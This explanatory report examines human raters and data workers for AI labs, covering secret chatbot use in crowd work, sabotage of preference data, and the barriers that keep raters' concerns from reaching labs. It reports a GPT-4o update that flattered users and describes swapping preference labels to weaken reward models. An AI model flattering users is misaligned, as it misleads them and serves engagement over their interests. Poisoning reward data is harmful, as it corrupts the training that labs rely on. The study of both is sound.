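The most frequently quoted figures are from 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. Using keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. But summaries by workers who were asked not to use AI also contained fewer of the essential keywords. Chatbots summarise well, so these rates are weak evidence of how often workers use AI for other tasks.

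The best current measurement is much lower, at 1% of submissions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and took part in studies on Prolific. They matched chat times to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any answers. The rate did not rise over that period. Although 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

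This method can miss cases because about three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services whose records the researchers did not have. But weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than the average worker does.

Asking workers whether they use AI seems to work badly. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, Sehgal and colleagues asked some directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said yes. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which ones. That method gave an estimate of 14%. But 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if those users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole group should have said yes. The 408 may have been more active on Prolific, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

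The platform matters a great deal. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two sites in the summer of 2025, and flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together or may not have been separate people.

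None of this research covers raters employed by vendors. Vendors can dismiss them, which should discourage AI use, but Sehgal and colleagues found AI use more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and the expert work that Mercor sells is both long and well paid.

### Why it is hard to catch

Xu and Malkin recorded what people copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from somewhere else, anyone who pasted text for every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. This method would wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in another program and miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answers. The researchers could not verify who had used AI, so even their figures of 8% and 84% are estimates.

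Two researchers who read the answers without relying on the copying data thought 11 of the flagged participants were genuine and suspected 6 others. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everybody else, though the difference may be due to chance. Yet unusually fast work is one of the signs OpenAI's reviewers look for, and many academics rely on it too. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 gave fast completion as a sign.

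Even testing a detector is difficult, because it requires answers known to come from people. *Just Be Human* (2026) used 914 Prolific participants as its human comparison group but could not rule out that some of them had used AI. When Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about AI-written answers, nine of the researchers admitted using AI to write some of their own survey answers.

AI use is even harder to detect in ratings than in essays, where a detector can look for stock phrases. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks "A" leaves no text to check. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other short, fixed answers, but Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended questions. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly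 banned AI and a payment decision was on record. The check questions that vendors use are also a weak safeguard, because current chatbots can usually answer them.

A person's whole record reveals more than any single answer. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use shows up in patterns across all of a respondent's answers, which supports the rule OpenAI's reviewers follow. A few people account for most of the AI use on Prolific, so following workers across many tasks should also catch more of it than checking tasks one by one.

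### When agreement stops being evidence

Labs and vendors often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, which works if the raters reach their judgments independently. Suppose five people judge which of two answers is factually correct, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All five will agree on about a third of the questions, and they will be wrong on only about one in a thousand of those.

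Now suppose all five raters secretly ask the same model, which is right 90% of the time. They agree on every question, including the one in ten that the model gets wrong. If the lab measures quality by agreement, the ratings seem to have improved. But the majority of five independent raters would have been right 94% of the time, so the lab has lost accuracy even though the model is more accurate than any one rater. Three raters copying the model are enough to cause this loss, because the other two can't outvote them.

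Even when they don't use AI, real raters share some mistakes, such as trusting confident prose, so five people are less reliable in practice than in this example. Having raters use different chatbots doesn't fully solve the problem, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure what raters add beyond the model. The lab has a popular model answer some of the same questions. It then takes the questions for which the model chose A and checks whether two raters' answers match more often on the same question than across two different questions. Careful raters' answers do, because both raters tend to notice the cases in which A was wrong. Raters who copy the model answer A every time, so their answers match just as often across different questions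 and they score about zero. Raters who click at random also score about zero.

In simulations based on two sets of subjective labels, this method worked better than existing ones. But it depends on the lab guessing roughly which model the raters are using, and it may fail when a rater does the work properly and then mixes the chatbot's answer with their own.

### Why not let AI do the rating?

If a model is right more often than the rater, asking it may improve her rating. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 labelled data better than people on four of five types of task, at about a twentieth of the cost. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3.5. Developers also use AI raters openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists more than a dozen models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, that chose between answers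 under nearly the same guideline as the project's human annotators.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites research in which small changes to the instructions altered AI raters' labels, and in which models did worse on hate speech, sarcasm and questions that needed specialised knowledge. A lab can test for these weaknesses, use several models and send difficult cases to people, but only if it knows that AI produced the ratings.

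Undisclosed use of AI does the most harm when the lab is relying on people to check an AI grader. If the supposedly human ratings came from the same model as the grader, they will agree with the grader's, and the lab will conclude that its grader works. Even a small number of real human labels can be valuable for this check. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of AI labels in scientific research, found that 100 human labels protected against false findings better than sophisticated corrections based on AI.

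Undisclosed AI use also matters when a lab wants to know what people prefer, or is paying a specialist for knowledge that models lack. Contractors on Project Lily read real ChatGPT conversations, which can contain personal information. Pasting one into another company's chatbot would give that company any personal details it contains. A rater who copies and pastes without reading will not notice a dangerous answer, so she can't report it. Using AI to correct a comment's grammar does far less damage, although OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to do even that.

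### Guessing and sabotage

The contractor who admitted to sabotage told Cox that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", but doubted that the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of others were rating the same sort of material.

One saboteur on a large project would probably have little effect. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on a well-known set of human preferences after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs, as if a rater had deliberately picked the worse answer. Swapping about 16% of the pairs halved the average gap between the two answers' rewards in a small model, while a larger model required about 33%. In the medicines example, the reward gap would also halve if one rater in six always chose the dangerous answer. A single saboteur among 300 raters with equal workloads would supply only a third of one percent of the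 ratings.

One saboteur can do more harm on a specialist project because there are fewer raters. If six pharmacists share the rating of answers about drug interactions equally, one saboteur supplies 17% of the ratings. Wu's percentages are a rough guide, because even the larger of the two models was tiny by the standards of a frontier lab, and larger reward models may be more robust. Swaps also did much more damage on pairs that were hard to tell apart, where honest raters are most likely to make mistakes too.

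The usual test of a reward model, which measures how often it ranks two answers in the right order, would give a lab little warning. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points. The model usually still ranked the answers correctly, but the gap between their rewards shrank. When Wu swapped half of the pairs, using the reward model to pick the best of many answers was no better than picking at random, even though the model's own scores kept rising.

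Random guesses should do less harm than sabotage, but careless raters may not choose at random. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Chance explains some of these changes because fewer ratings remained, but the paper also found that the inconsistent ratings leaned in a particular direction.

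Asking raters to explain their choices won't reliably expose guessing. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people on Prolific chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They didn't notice in 91% of those cases, and the reasons they gave were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. If honest raters can defend a choice they never made, a reviewer will have trouble recognising a guess from its explanation.

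## Do raters know anything that the labs do not?

Raters rarely know of a fault that a lab couldn't have found in its own records. But a lab has to know what to look for, and people have at least twice noticed something odd about an OpenAI model before anyone had built a test for it. In both cases, most of them were OpenAI staff or ChatGPT users, so the cases are limited evidence about contractors.

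### The sceptical case

A rater who reads 200 answers a week has about a 2% chance each week of seeing a fault that appears in one answer in 10,000. If she sees it, she can't tell whether it is a pattern or a fluke. A lab that searched a million answers for the same fault would find about a hundred examples and could sort them by model version, country or user setting.

Her 200 answers aren't a representative sample either. The lab or the vendor chose them, and some may come from a version the lab never released. A red-team contractor sees an even less representative sample, because he spends his day trying to provoke bad answers. Neither learns what happened to their work. A rater who reports a fault in January and sees it again in March may think nobody listened, even if engineers have already fixed it in a version she hasn't been shown. She may also be wrong, as raters often are about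 answers that sound confident.

Labs also have other ways to find problems. Google (2025) describes using AI raters to speed up evaluation, synthetic data to test at a larger scale, and user feedback after launch to fix problems quickly.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that only a lab could do, because no rater could have reached its findings from what she saw on her screen. OpenAI's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that one optional personality, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. It then compared answers from training and traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage that personality, which favoured answers with creatures in them in 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked.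 The habit had then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting.

However, OpenAI discovered the goblins after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. It began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. No failed test or odd training metric had revealed the problem. The sceptic is right that the lab didn't need raters for this, since its users and staff noticed anyway. But waiting for users to notice a fault is acceptable only when the fault does as little harm as this one.

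### What the lab's records leave out

A lab that collects only scores from 1 to 5 knows that a rater disliked an answer, but not why. For *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts, mark the words that influenced them, and explain which parts of their own background mattered. The workers described doubts, personal experiences and attempts to imagine how someone else would read the text, and some changed their minds as they wrote, none of which a fairness score would have shown.

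The process was also slow. Participants took an average of 32 minutes to reflect on their background and judge two texts, which cost about £4.80 per participant at the study's rate of £9 an hour. Some of the questions also left them emotionally exposed. No lab could do this for a million ratings, but it could ask raters for a sentence or two where they disagree.

Raters also know how they produced their ratings. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, found that workers in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the client wants, to avoid losing money, and that people checking a machine's suggestion tend to confirm it if it looks plausible. The lab then sees agreement and has no record of the doubts. It also has no record of a rater running out of time or secretly asking a chatbot. More ratings won't help in these cases, or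 with any other mistake that raters share, and this seems to merit more attention than the sceptical case gives it.

Changes to instructions are a weaker example, because the lab or its vendor wrote them. Google already knew about its rule against skipping specialised prompts, even though the public did not. The raters could have told Google about the rule's effects, such as which medical questions they were now guessing at.

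Raters know more than a lab's central staff when a chatbot answers in a language that few of those staff speak. For Meta's *MENLO* dataset, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) recruited native speakers of 47 language varieties, each from the region where people speak that variety. The speakers scored pairs of chatbot answers for fluency, tone and local knowledge, such as what a guest might be expected to do at a holiday meal. Eight AI models then scored the same answers. Without special training, the best model matched the human verdict of win, loss or tie only about 59% of the time.

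After Whitehouse and colleagues trained a model on the native speakers' ratings, its ratings matched people's about as closely as people's ratings matched one another's. So a lab can copy much of this knowledge, but people have to supply it first. AI evaluators also gave higher estimates of how much a chatbot had improved than human raters did. Newer models are probably better judges, but a lab would need native speakers to check that.

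### The GPT-4o update

The best test of whether human impressions add anything is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. Staff had noticed something wrong, but the measurements looked good, and OpenAI has publicly explained how it chose between them.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for an update to ChatGPT and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing how they responded. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

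HH then had to undergo a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. In this check, people who know how the model should behave talk to it at length and judge whether it does. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

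OpenAI's own account, published on 2 May, describes a vaguer warning. It says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, that some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and that some had said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but used milder words in their formal feedback. The accounts agree that testers had misgivings and that OpenAI launched the update anyway.

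The evidence on the other side was the A/B test and what OpenAI calls offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions before launch. Both looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The good results were therefore consistent with the testers' concerns. Sycophancy may even have improved the A/B results, since flattered users are more likely to approve of an answer and come back.

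OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

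OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes that had each looked useful alone, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If the testers let the March version through without objecting, their judgement was less reliable than the story of HH suggests.

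OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
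- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

#### How far the case applies to contractors

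The testers who doubted HH were experienced model designers at OpenAI. They knew they were testing a candidate for release and could discuss it with colleagues, whereas a contractor at a vendor may not know whose model she is rating. If OpenAI overruled its own specialists, it would hardly have given more weight to a contractor's unease.

The case is weaker evidence that contractors would have noticed the fault. A rater who compares single replies might well prefer the flattering one, as the users in the A/B test did. OpenAI also hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, so it's unclear how much weight their hunches deserve.

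In 2024, external red-teamers with early access to ChatGPT's new voice mode began thanking it more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The new feature led OpenAI to study its users' emotional well-being for the first time, with researchers at MIT. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that voice made no difference and that the heaviest users fared worst. Heavy use may not be the cause, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more. The testers' behaviour had hinted at a real problem, emotional attachment, but blaming the voice for it would have been wrong.

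### When raters disagree

If one rater in three sees a problem, a lab that uses the majority label will record no problem. Whether the lab loses information depends on why that rater disagreed. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes errors, such as a slip or a misread instruction, from differences between valid labels.

Errors seem to account for only a minority of disagreements between raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research on two public collections of preferences between chatbot answers, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet the developers of major preference datasets have used a single annotator or merged several judgements into one.

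Much of the disagreement lost when raters' judgments are merged has nothing to do with safety. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters differ over how long an answer should be, how to lay it out, and matters of taste. They also disagree about when a model should refuse a request on safety grounds, and about which of two refusals is better. A lab that keeps only the winning answer won't see that its raters disagreed about when the model should refuse.

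The most detailed recent evidence comes from *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), in which native speakers of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic judged whether YouTube comments were sexist. Three people labelled each of the 6,731 comments in their own dialect, and they disagreed on 34%. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because every annotator got at least 95% of the hidden check questions right and they usually gave the same label when a comment came up again. The check questions were clear cases, though, so they don't show how carefully people handled difficult ones. The annotators seem to have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%.

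By majority vote, annotators labelled about 58% of all the comments not sexist. For 28% of those, one of the three annotators had labelled the comment sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga also found that models made more of their errors on comments the annotators disagreed on, and that models with similar overall scores made opposite kinds of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 out of 1, and a smaller Arabic model trained on the labels scored 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged religious advice about modest dress, while the smaller models missed implied sexism.

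When the researchers kept the disagreement by training the smaller models on the proportion of votes instead of the verdict, the models matched people better on contested comments but worse on the ones everybody agreed about. The models still couldn't reliably tell which comments people would dispute.

A majority vote treats a question that has a right answer, such as whether two medicines are safe together, the same way as one that may have no single right answer, such as whether something is sexist. If the only pharmacist among five raters disagrees with the others about the medicines, the other four are probably wrong.

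### A fault that one rater in five can see

In ten of 10,000 hypothetical conversations between a chatbot and users in Morocco, the user says in local slang that he is going to hurt himself. The chatbot misreads the phrase as harmless and gives a cheerful answer. All the lab's raters read Arabic, but only one in five knows the slang. Those who do mark the answer as dangerous, and the others pass it.

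The table shows what happens to one of these ten answers when the lab picks its raters at random from a large pool.

| Raters per answer | Chance that a majority marks it dangerous | Chance that at least one rater does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% |
| 11 | 1% | 91% |

With eleven raters, the lab's data almost certainly contains the warning, but taking the majority vote almost certainly removes it. Paying for more ratings makes both outcomes more likely.

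A sceptic could reasonably object to the lab investigating every answer that even one rater marks as dangerous. If each rater also marks 5% of harmless answers as dangerous by mistake, using five raters per answer would produce about 2,260 false alarms, and the lab would still find only about seven of the ten real cases.

Sending each conversation to two people who know the slang, and investigating the answers that both mark, would work far better. This takes 20,000 ratings instead of 50,000 and, if the two people's mistakes are unrelated, finds all ten cases with about 25 false alarms. Real speakers of a dialect won't always agree this closely, as the Moroccan annotators' views on sexism show, but they are more likely to agree on what a phrase means than on whether it is offensive.

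This only works if the lab knows which raters have the relevant knowledge. *NUTMEG*, a statistical method by Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping disagreements that follow group lines. On artificial data, it recovered the right labels better than traditional ways of combining them. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes another approach, in which annotators explain their labels and people then judge whether the explanations are valid. Here one sentence about the slang would be enough. Although people can invent reasons for choices they never made, anyone who speaks the dialect can check what a phrase means.

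### New, duplicated or ignored

A lab is least likely to already know what its forms have no place for, such as why a rater objected, what a phrase means to local people, or that the rater had no time to check the facts. The first report of a fault that nobody has a test for is also likely to be new to the lab. Some of this knowledge stops being new quite quickly. OpenAI could have learned something important from a report in April 2025 that a model flattered its users, but once it was testing every release for flattery, most such reports would only have confirmed its own results.

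Raters mostly give the lab information it already has when they report how common a known fault is, which requests users often make, or that their instructions have changed. These reports can still be useful as a check on the lab's own figures, and to regulators and the public, who don't have the lab's data.

A lab may also hold information it has not looked at. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. When it later analysed a sample, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. A rater who had read a few such conversations could have given OpenAI a reason to look earlier, though she could not have estimated that number.

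Sometimes the lab already has both the information and the warning. OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts about HH before the launch. The "undress" requests that xAI's data workers saw went to a service xAI ran, and users had complained publicly months before the company built the image editor into X. More reports from the data workers would have given xAI little information that it couldn't already see.

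## Why does what they know rarely reach the people who decide?

A rater's concern usually has to pass through a team lead, one or two employers and the lab's data team before it reaches anyone who decides whether to release a model. The people in between mostly pass on finished ratings, because that is what their jobs require. A rater who wants to go around them has often signed a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids workers to reveal what they learn on the job, and can lose access to the work without an explanation.

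No public record follows one contractor's concern all the way through a lab. The evidence on different stages comes from different companies, and much more of it is about vendors than about labs.

### From the rater's screen to the release decision

A rater in Arkansas who works for GlobalLogic through the staffing firm Cynet told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a model's answer that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The rater called the advice "completely false", but some clinical trials have found that ginkgo extract helps, so a doctor would need to review the answer. The rater also worried, more broadly, that the model was in effect diagnosing people, who might then treat themselves and see a doctor too late.

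The union and TechEquity do not report whether the rater raised this at work. The first obstacle is the task screen, where a rater can give an answer a low mark but often has nowhere to write that the model should not be prescribing at all. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews between 2019 and 2021, mostly with data workers at an Argentine vendor and on three platforms in Venezuela. The platform workers had no way to send feedback to the companies that ordered the tasks. One company asked them to label images as racist or not, but told them not to count antisemitic content as racist.

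The Venezuelan workers instead used Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn one another about tasks with bugs that would mark correct work as wrong. The companies that could have fixed the bugs presumably learned of them only after the workers did.

Raters' low marks do reach managers, but they are averaged with other scores and separated from the reasons for them. Suppose 98% of a model's health answers average 4.2 out of 5, and the other 2% are dangerous and score 1. The overall average is 4.14. A manager comparing this model with a version that averages 4.2 would hardly notice the difference, and could not tell whether it came from dangerous advice or dull prose.

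The rater could also write to a team lead, who has to keep the work moving. When a former Outlier worker wanted to dispute a reviewer's mark, managers answered that "it's a numbers game" and that more good work would raise his average. This was decent advice about his score, but it didn't settle whether he or the reviewer was right. A concern about medical advice would take longer to resolve than a disputed mark, and resolving it wouldn't improve the team's times.

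Concerns must next pass through the vendor, which could lose its contract. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labelling firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and computer-vision practitioners. In Buenos Aires, an annotator's question could go to a reviewer, then to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally a contact at the client. This route was for questions about how to label, and the client's answer was final. Managers at the Argentine vendor filtered other concerns, which "hardly ever reach requesters", according to *The Data-Production Dispositif*.

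Sometimes the client is at fault, not the vendor. The Argentine firm sent its clients a monthly report that included the problems it had run into. One of its quality analysts said that some clients insisted on getting the report but never looked at it.

Vendors also have reasons to keep quiet. An intern assessing the Sofia firm's social impact thought clients would prefer a company "that doesn't ask too many questions". The firm's founder also doubted that her clients would spend time or money on bias, and four managers at larger annotation companies described a similar lack of interest.

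Some vendors fix an AI tool's errors before the client sees them. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects through Accenture, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her team spends about a quarter of the day on complaints about errors. The client wants proof that its own AI tool made the errors, so the writers search through old versions to find out. But they have to fix all the tool's errors before delivery anyway, which makes the tool look better.

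The lab receives the vendor's work as purchased data. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) explains why that data may get little attention there. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as cancer detection and wildlife protection in India, the United States and East and West Africa. Developers won jobs and prestige by building models and treated data as "operations". Almost all the interviewees (92%) had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data goes unnoticed and causes bigger problems later.

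In one Indian project, developers trained a model to predict where poachers would strike. They learned that most of the poaching attacks were missing from their data only after the patrollers who used the model disputed its predictions. The developers had consulted the patrollers too late to use what they already knew in training the model.

The 92% is self-reported, and many of the respondents worked at small companies with little money for data. Labs in 2026 spend heavily on data from experts, so they must see some value in it. But a lab can pay a great deal for ratings without wanting to hear anything else from the raters. A German machine-learning engineer told Miceli and Posada that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines," a definition that would exclude most unexpected concerns.

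Very little is public about the last steps, when information passes from a lab's data team to its safety team and then to whoever approves the release. X's safety staff had trouble finding the right person at xAI, even though the two companies were closely linked, and a contractor would have a harder time. Concerns that reach the lab may still not change its decision, since OpenAI knew about its testers' doubts when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The red-teamers who heard GPT-4o imitate users' voices did get their finding into the system card, but OpenAI had asked them to look for new risks.

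Many concerns get lost in a long reporting chain, even if most people in it are conscientious. If each person passed on 70% of the concerns they heard, about half would get through a chain of two people, but only about 12% would get through a chain of six.

### Why many annotators don't object

Many of the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia did not think they had anything to report. Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the power to make one's own way of classifying the world seem natural. Annotators assumed that the client knew best because it was paying and knew what the product was for. One reviewer in Buenos Aires was sure of her interpretation until the client corrected her work, and she concluded that she had been wrong.

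In Sofia, a client wanted annotators to sort faces by sex, age and ethnicity, with seven options for ethnicity. Ali, who managed the project, found the categories obvious and said nobody had asked him about them. He took this to mean the work was easy. A manager at a lab could make the same mistake when nobody complains about a project.

Both firms deliberately hired people with few other options, such as refugees and young people from slums, and a language barrier hampered several of the interviews in Sofia. The Argentine firm appears in both of Miceli's studies, so the two studies are not fully independent. A lawyer or biologist who rates chatbots in 2026 may be much more willing to tell a client that it is wrong, but she would still need a channel for doing so.

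### What an NDA covers

Workers accept Claru AI's public *Annotator Master Services Agreement* by clicking a button or just by using the platform. They acknowledge that "all information accessed through the platform constitutes Confidential Information", which includes the client's identity, the guidelines, the quality standards and the material they label. They may not disclose any of it to a third party without written approval during the contract or for five years after it ends. If a worker threatens to do so, Claru can ask a court to stop them.

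The confidentiality section makes exceptions for information already public, disclosures required by law, and confidential talks with lawyers, accountants and banks. None is specifically for reporting a danger to the public. The law may protect some reports whatever the contract says, but a worker who has read only this section would not know that.

The agreement makes it harder for a worker to go around Claru. A lab that buys data from Claru may count as a third party, in which case a worker would need permission to write to the lab's safety team. The agreement doesn't stop a worker from telling Claru about a fault, so it can't explain why concerns get lost inside a vendor. Claru requires workers to immediately report data breaches and other security incidents that might affect its data or platform, but not dangerous model behaviour, which it could have added to the same sentence.

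AFP (2025) calls NDAs a common practice in the data-work industry. A data worker named Fuentes told the agency that a former employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but she could not name the employer because of an NDA.

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a study of working conditions, draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of the 105 workers Equidem approached in Colombia declined to be interviewed, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organisers and union leaders blamed NDAs. They are probably right about many of these workers, but those who declined did not give the reason themselves, and some may have been busy or wary of strangers.

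One Kenyan labeller said he could not tell even his family about the work. Workers who believe an NDA is that broad may also keep quiet about things it does not cover, such as concerns they are free to raise with their own employer.

### Not knowing the client or the purpose

Workers often can't tell what would be dangerous because they don't know what the work is for. When the Sofia firm marked damage on photographs of cars, its founder could only guess that the client served insurance companies. Ali, who briefed the annotators and checked their work, had no idea and had not asked. Another data worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had labelled satellite images without learning how the images would be used. Mislabelling a roof in such an image matters little if the client wants to sell solar panels, but it could get someone killed if the client is choosing military targets.

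Secrecy about the client also makes it harder for raters to spot problems, because a rater who has only a code name can't compare her instructions with the client's published policies. If she knew she was testing Gemini, for example, she could check Google's policies and notice if her instructions conflicted with them.

Managers sometimes know more than the workers but aren't allowed to tell them. A client of the Argentine vendor asked workers to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents to train a system that detects forgeries. The workers were uneasy, and their managers had to convince them that nobody would misuse the documents, even though an NDA limited what the managers could reveal about the client's plans.

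### Suspension, short jobs and fear

Vendors and platforms had suspended 31% of the workers in the American survey, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months for allegedly violating community guidelines. The worker contacted support and got what looked like an automated reply, then wrote to a favourite manager to say goodbye, and the manager eventually got the account restored. Another Outlier worker told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended him for an unspecified policy breach while he was waiting for his first $20 to $30, and never paid him.

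Neither of them had reported a safety problem, and these accounts don't show that vendors suspend people for doing so. But suspending people without giving reasons still does indirect harm, because a worker who complains on Monday and loses access on Thursday can't tell whether the two are connected, and neither can the colleagues who hear about it.

Some workers could lose the money they live on by disagreeing with a client. Olivia, a Venezuelan with diabetes, told Miceli and Posada that the platform was her only income, which she needed to buy insulin. Instructions on the platforms warned that people who gave "low quality responses" would be banned and not paid, and quality meant agreeing with the client. Gonzalo, another Venezuelan worker, had to label hateful posts, and could recognise hatred of Latin Americans better than the client could. But he said that the client would not count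 a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would mark his work wrong if he did.

American workers describe the same fear. A Texan who works for Digitive and has post-traumatic stress disorder said the worst part of handling disturbing material was having to stay silent about it, because anyone who complained could lose their job at any moment. Several GlobalLogic raters have alleged retaliation for speaking out.

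Turnover makes all this worse. The median worker in the American survey had been in the job for a year, which is long enough to notice that a model's answers have changed but often too short to find out whom to tell. When these workers leave, they take that knowledge with them, and a contract like Claru's would require them to keep quiet for another five years.

### Outsourcing and legal responsibility

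Outsourcing separates the lab from the worker legally as well as practically. Labour researchers call this a fissured workplace, in which a company limits its responsibility for the people who make its product by hiring them through other firms. Google, for example, says GlobalLogic's raters are not employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In the United States, a company that controls another firm's workers closely enough can become their joint employer and share legal duties towards them, so a lab's lawyers may not want it to deal with raters directly.

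Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee argue that the technology companies designed these layers to escape responsibility. The layers do have that effect, but it is harder to prove that the companies intended it. Vendors also recruit thousands of people quickly, find speakers of rare languages and let a lab end a project without dismissing its own staff. A lab could use vendors for those reasons alone and still end up with nobody who has to answer a rater's message.

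Miceli and colleagues found that the firms kept no record of who had made which decision about the labels, or why. With so many people involved, it was hard to say who was responsible for a bad decision. The same lack of records would make it hard to find out later who had received a warning. Labs could still accept safety reports, though. Google, for example, could read a rater's message about dangerous medical advice without taking over responsibility for her pay or hours.

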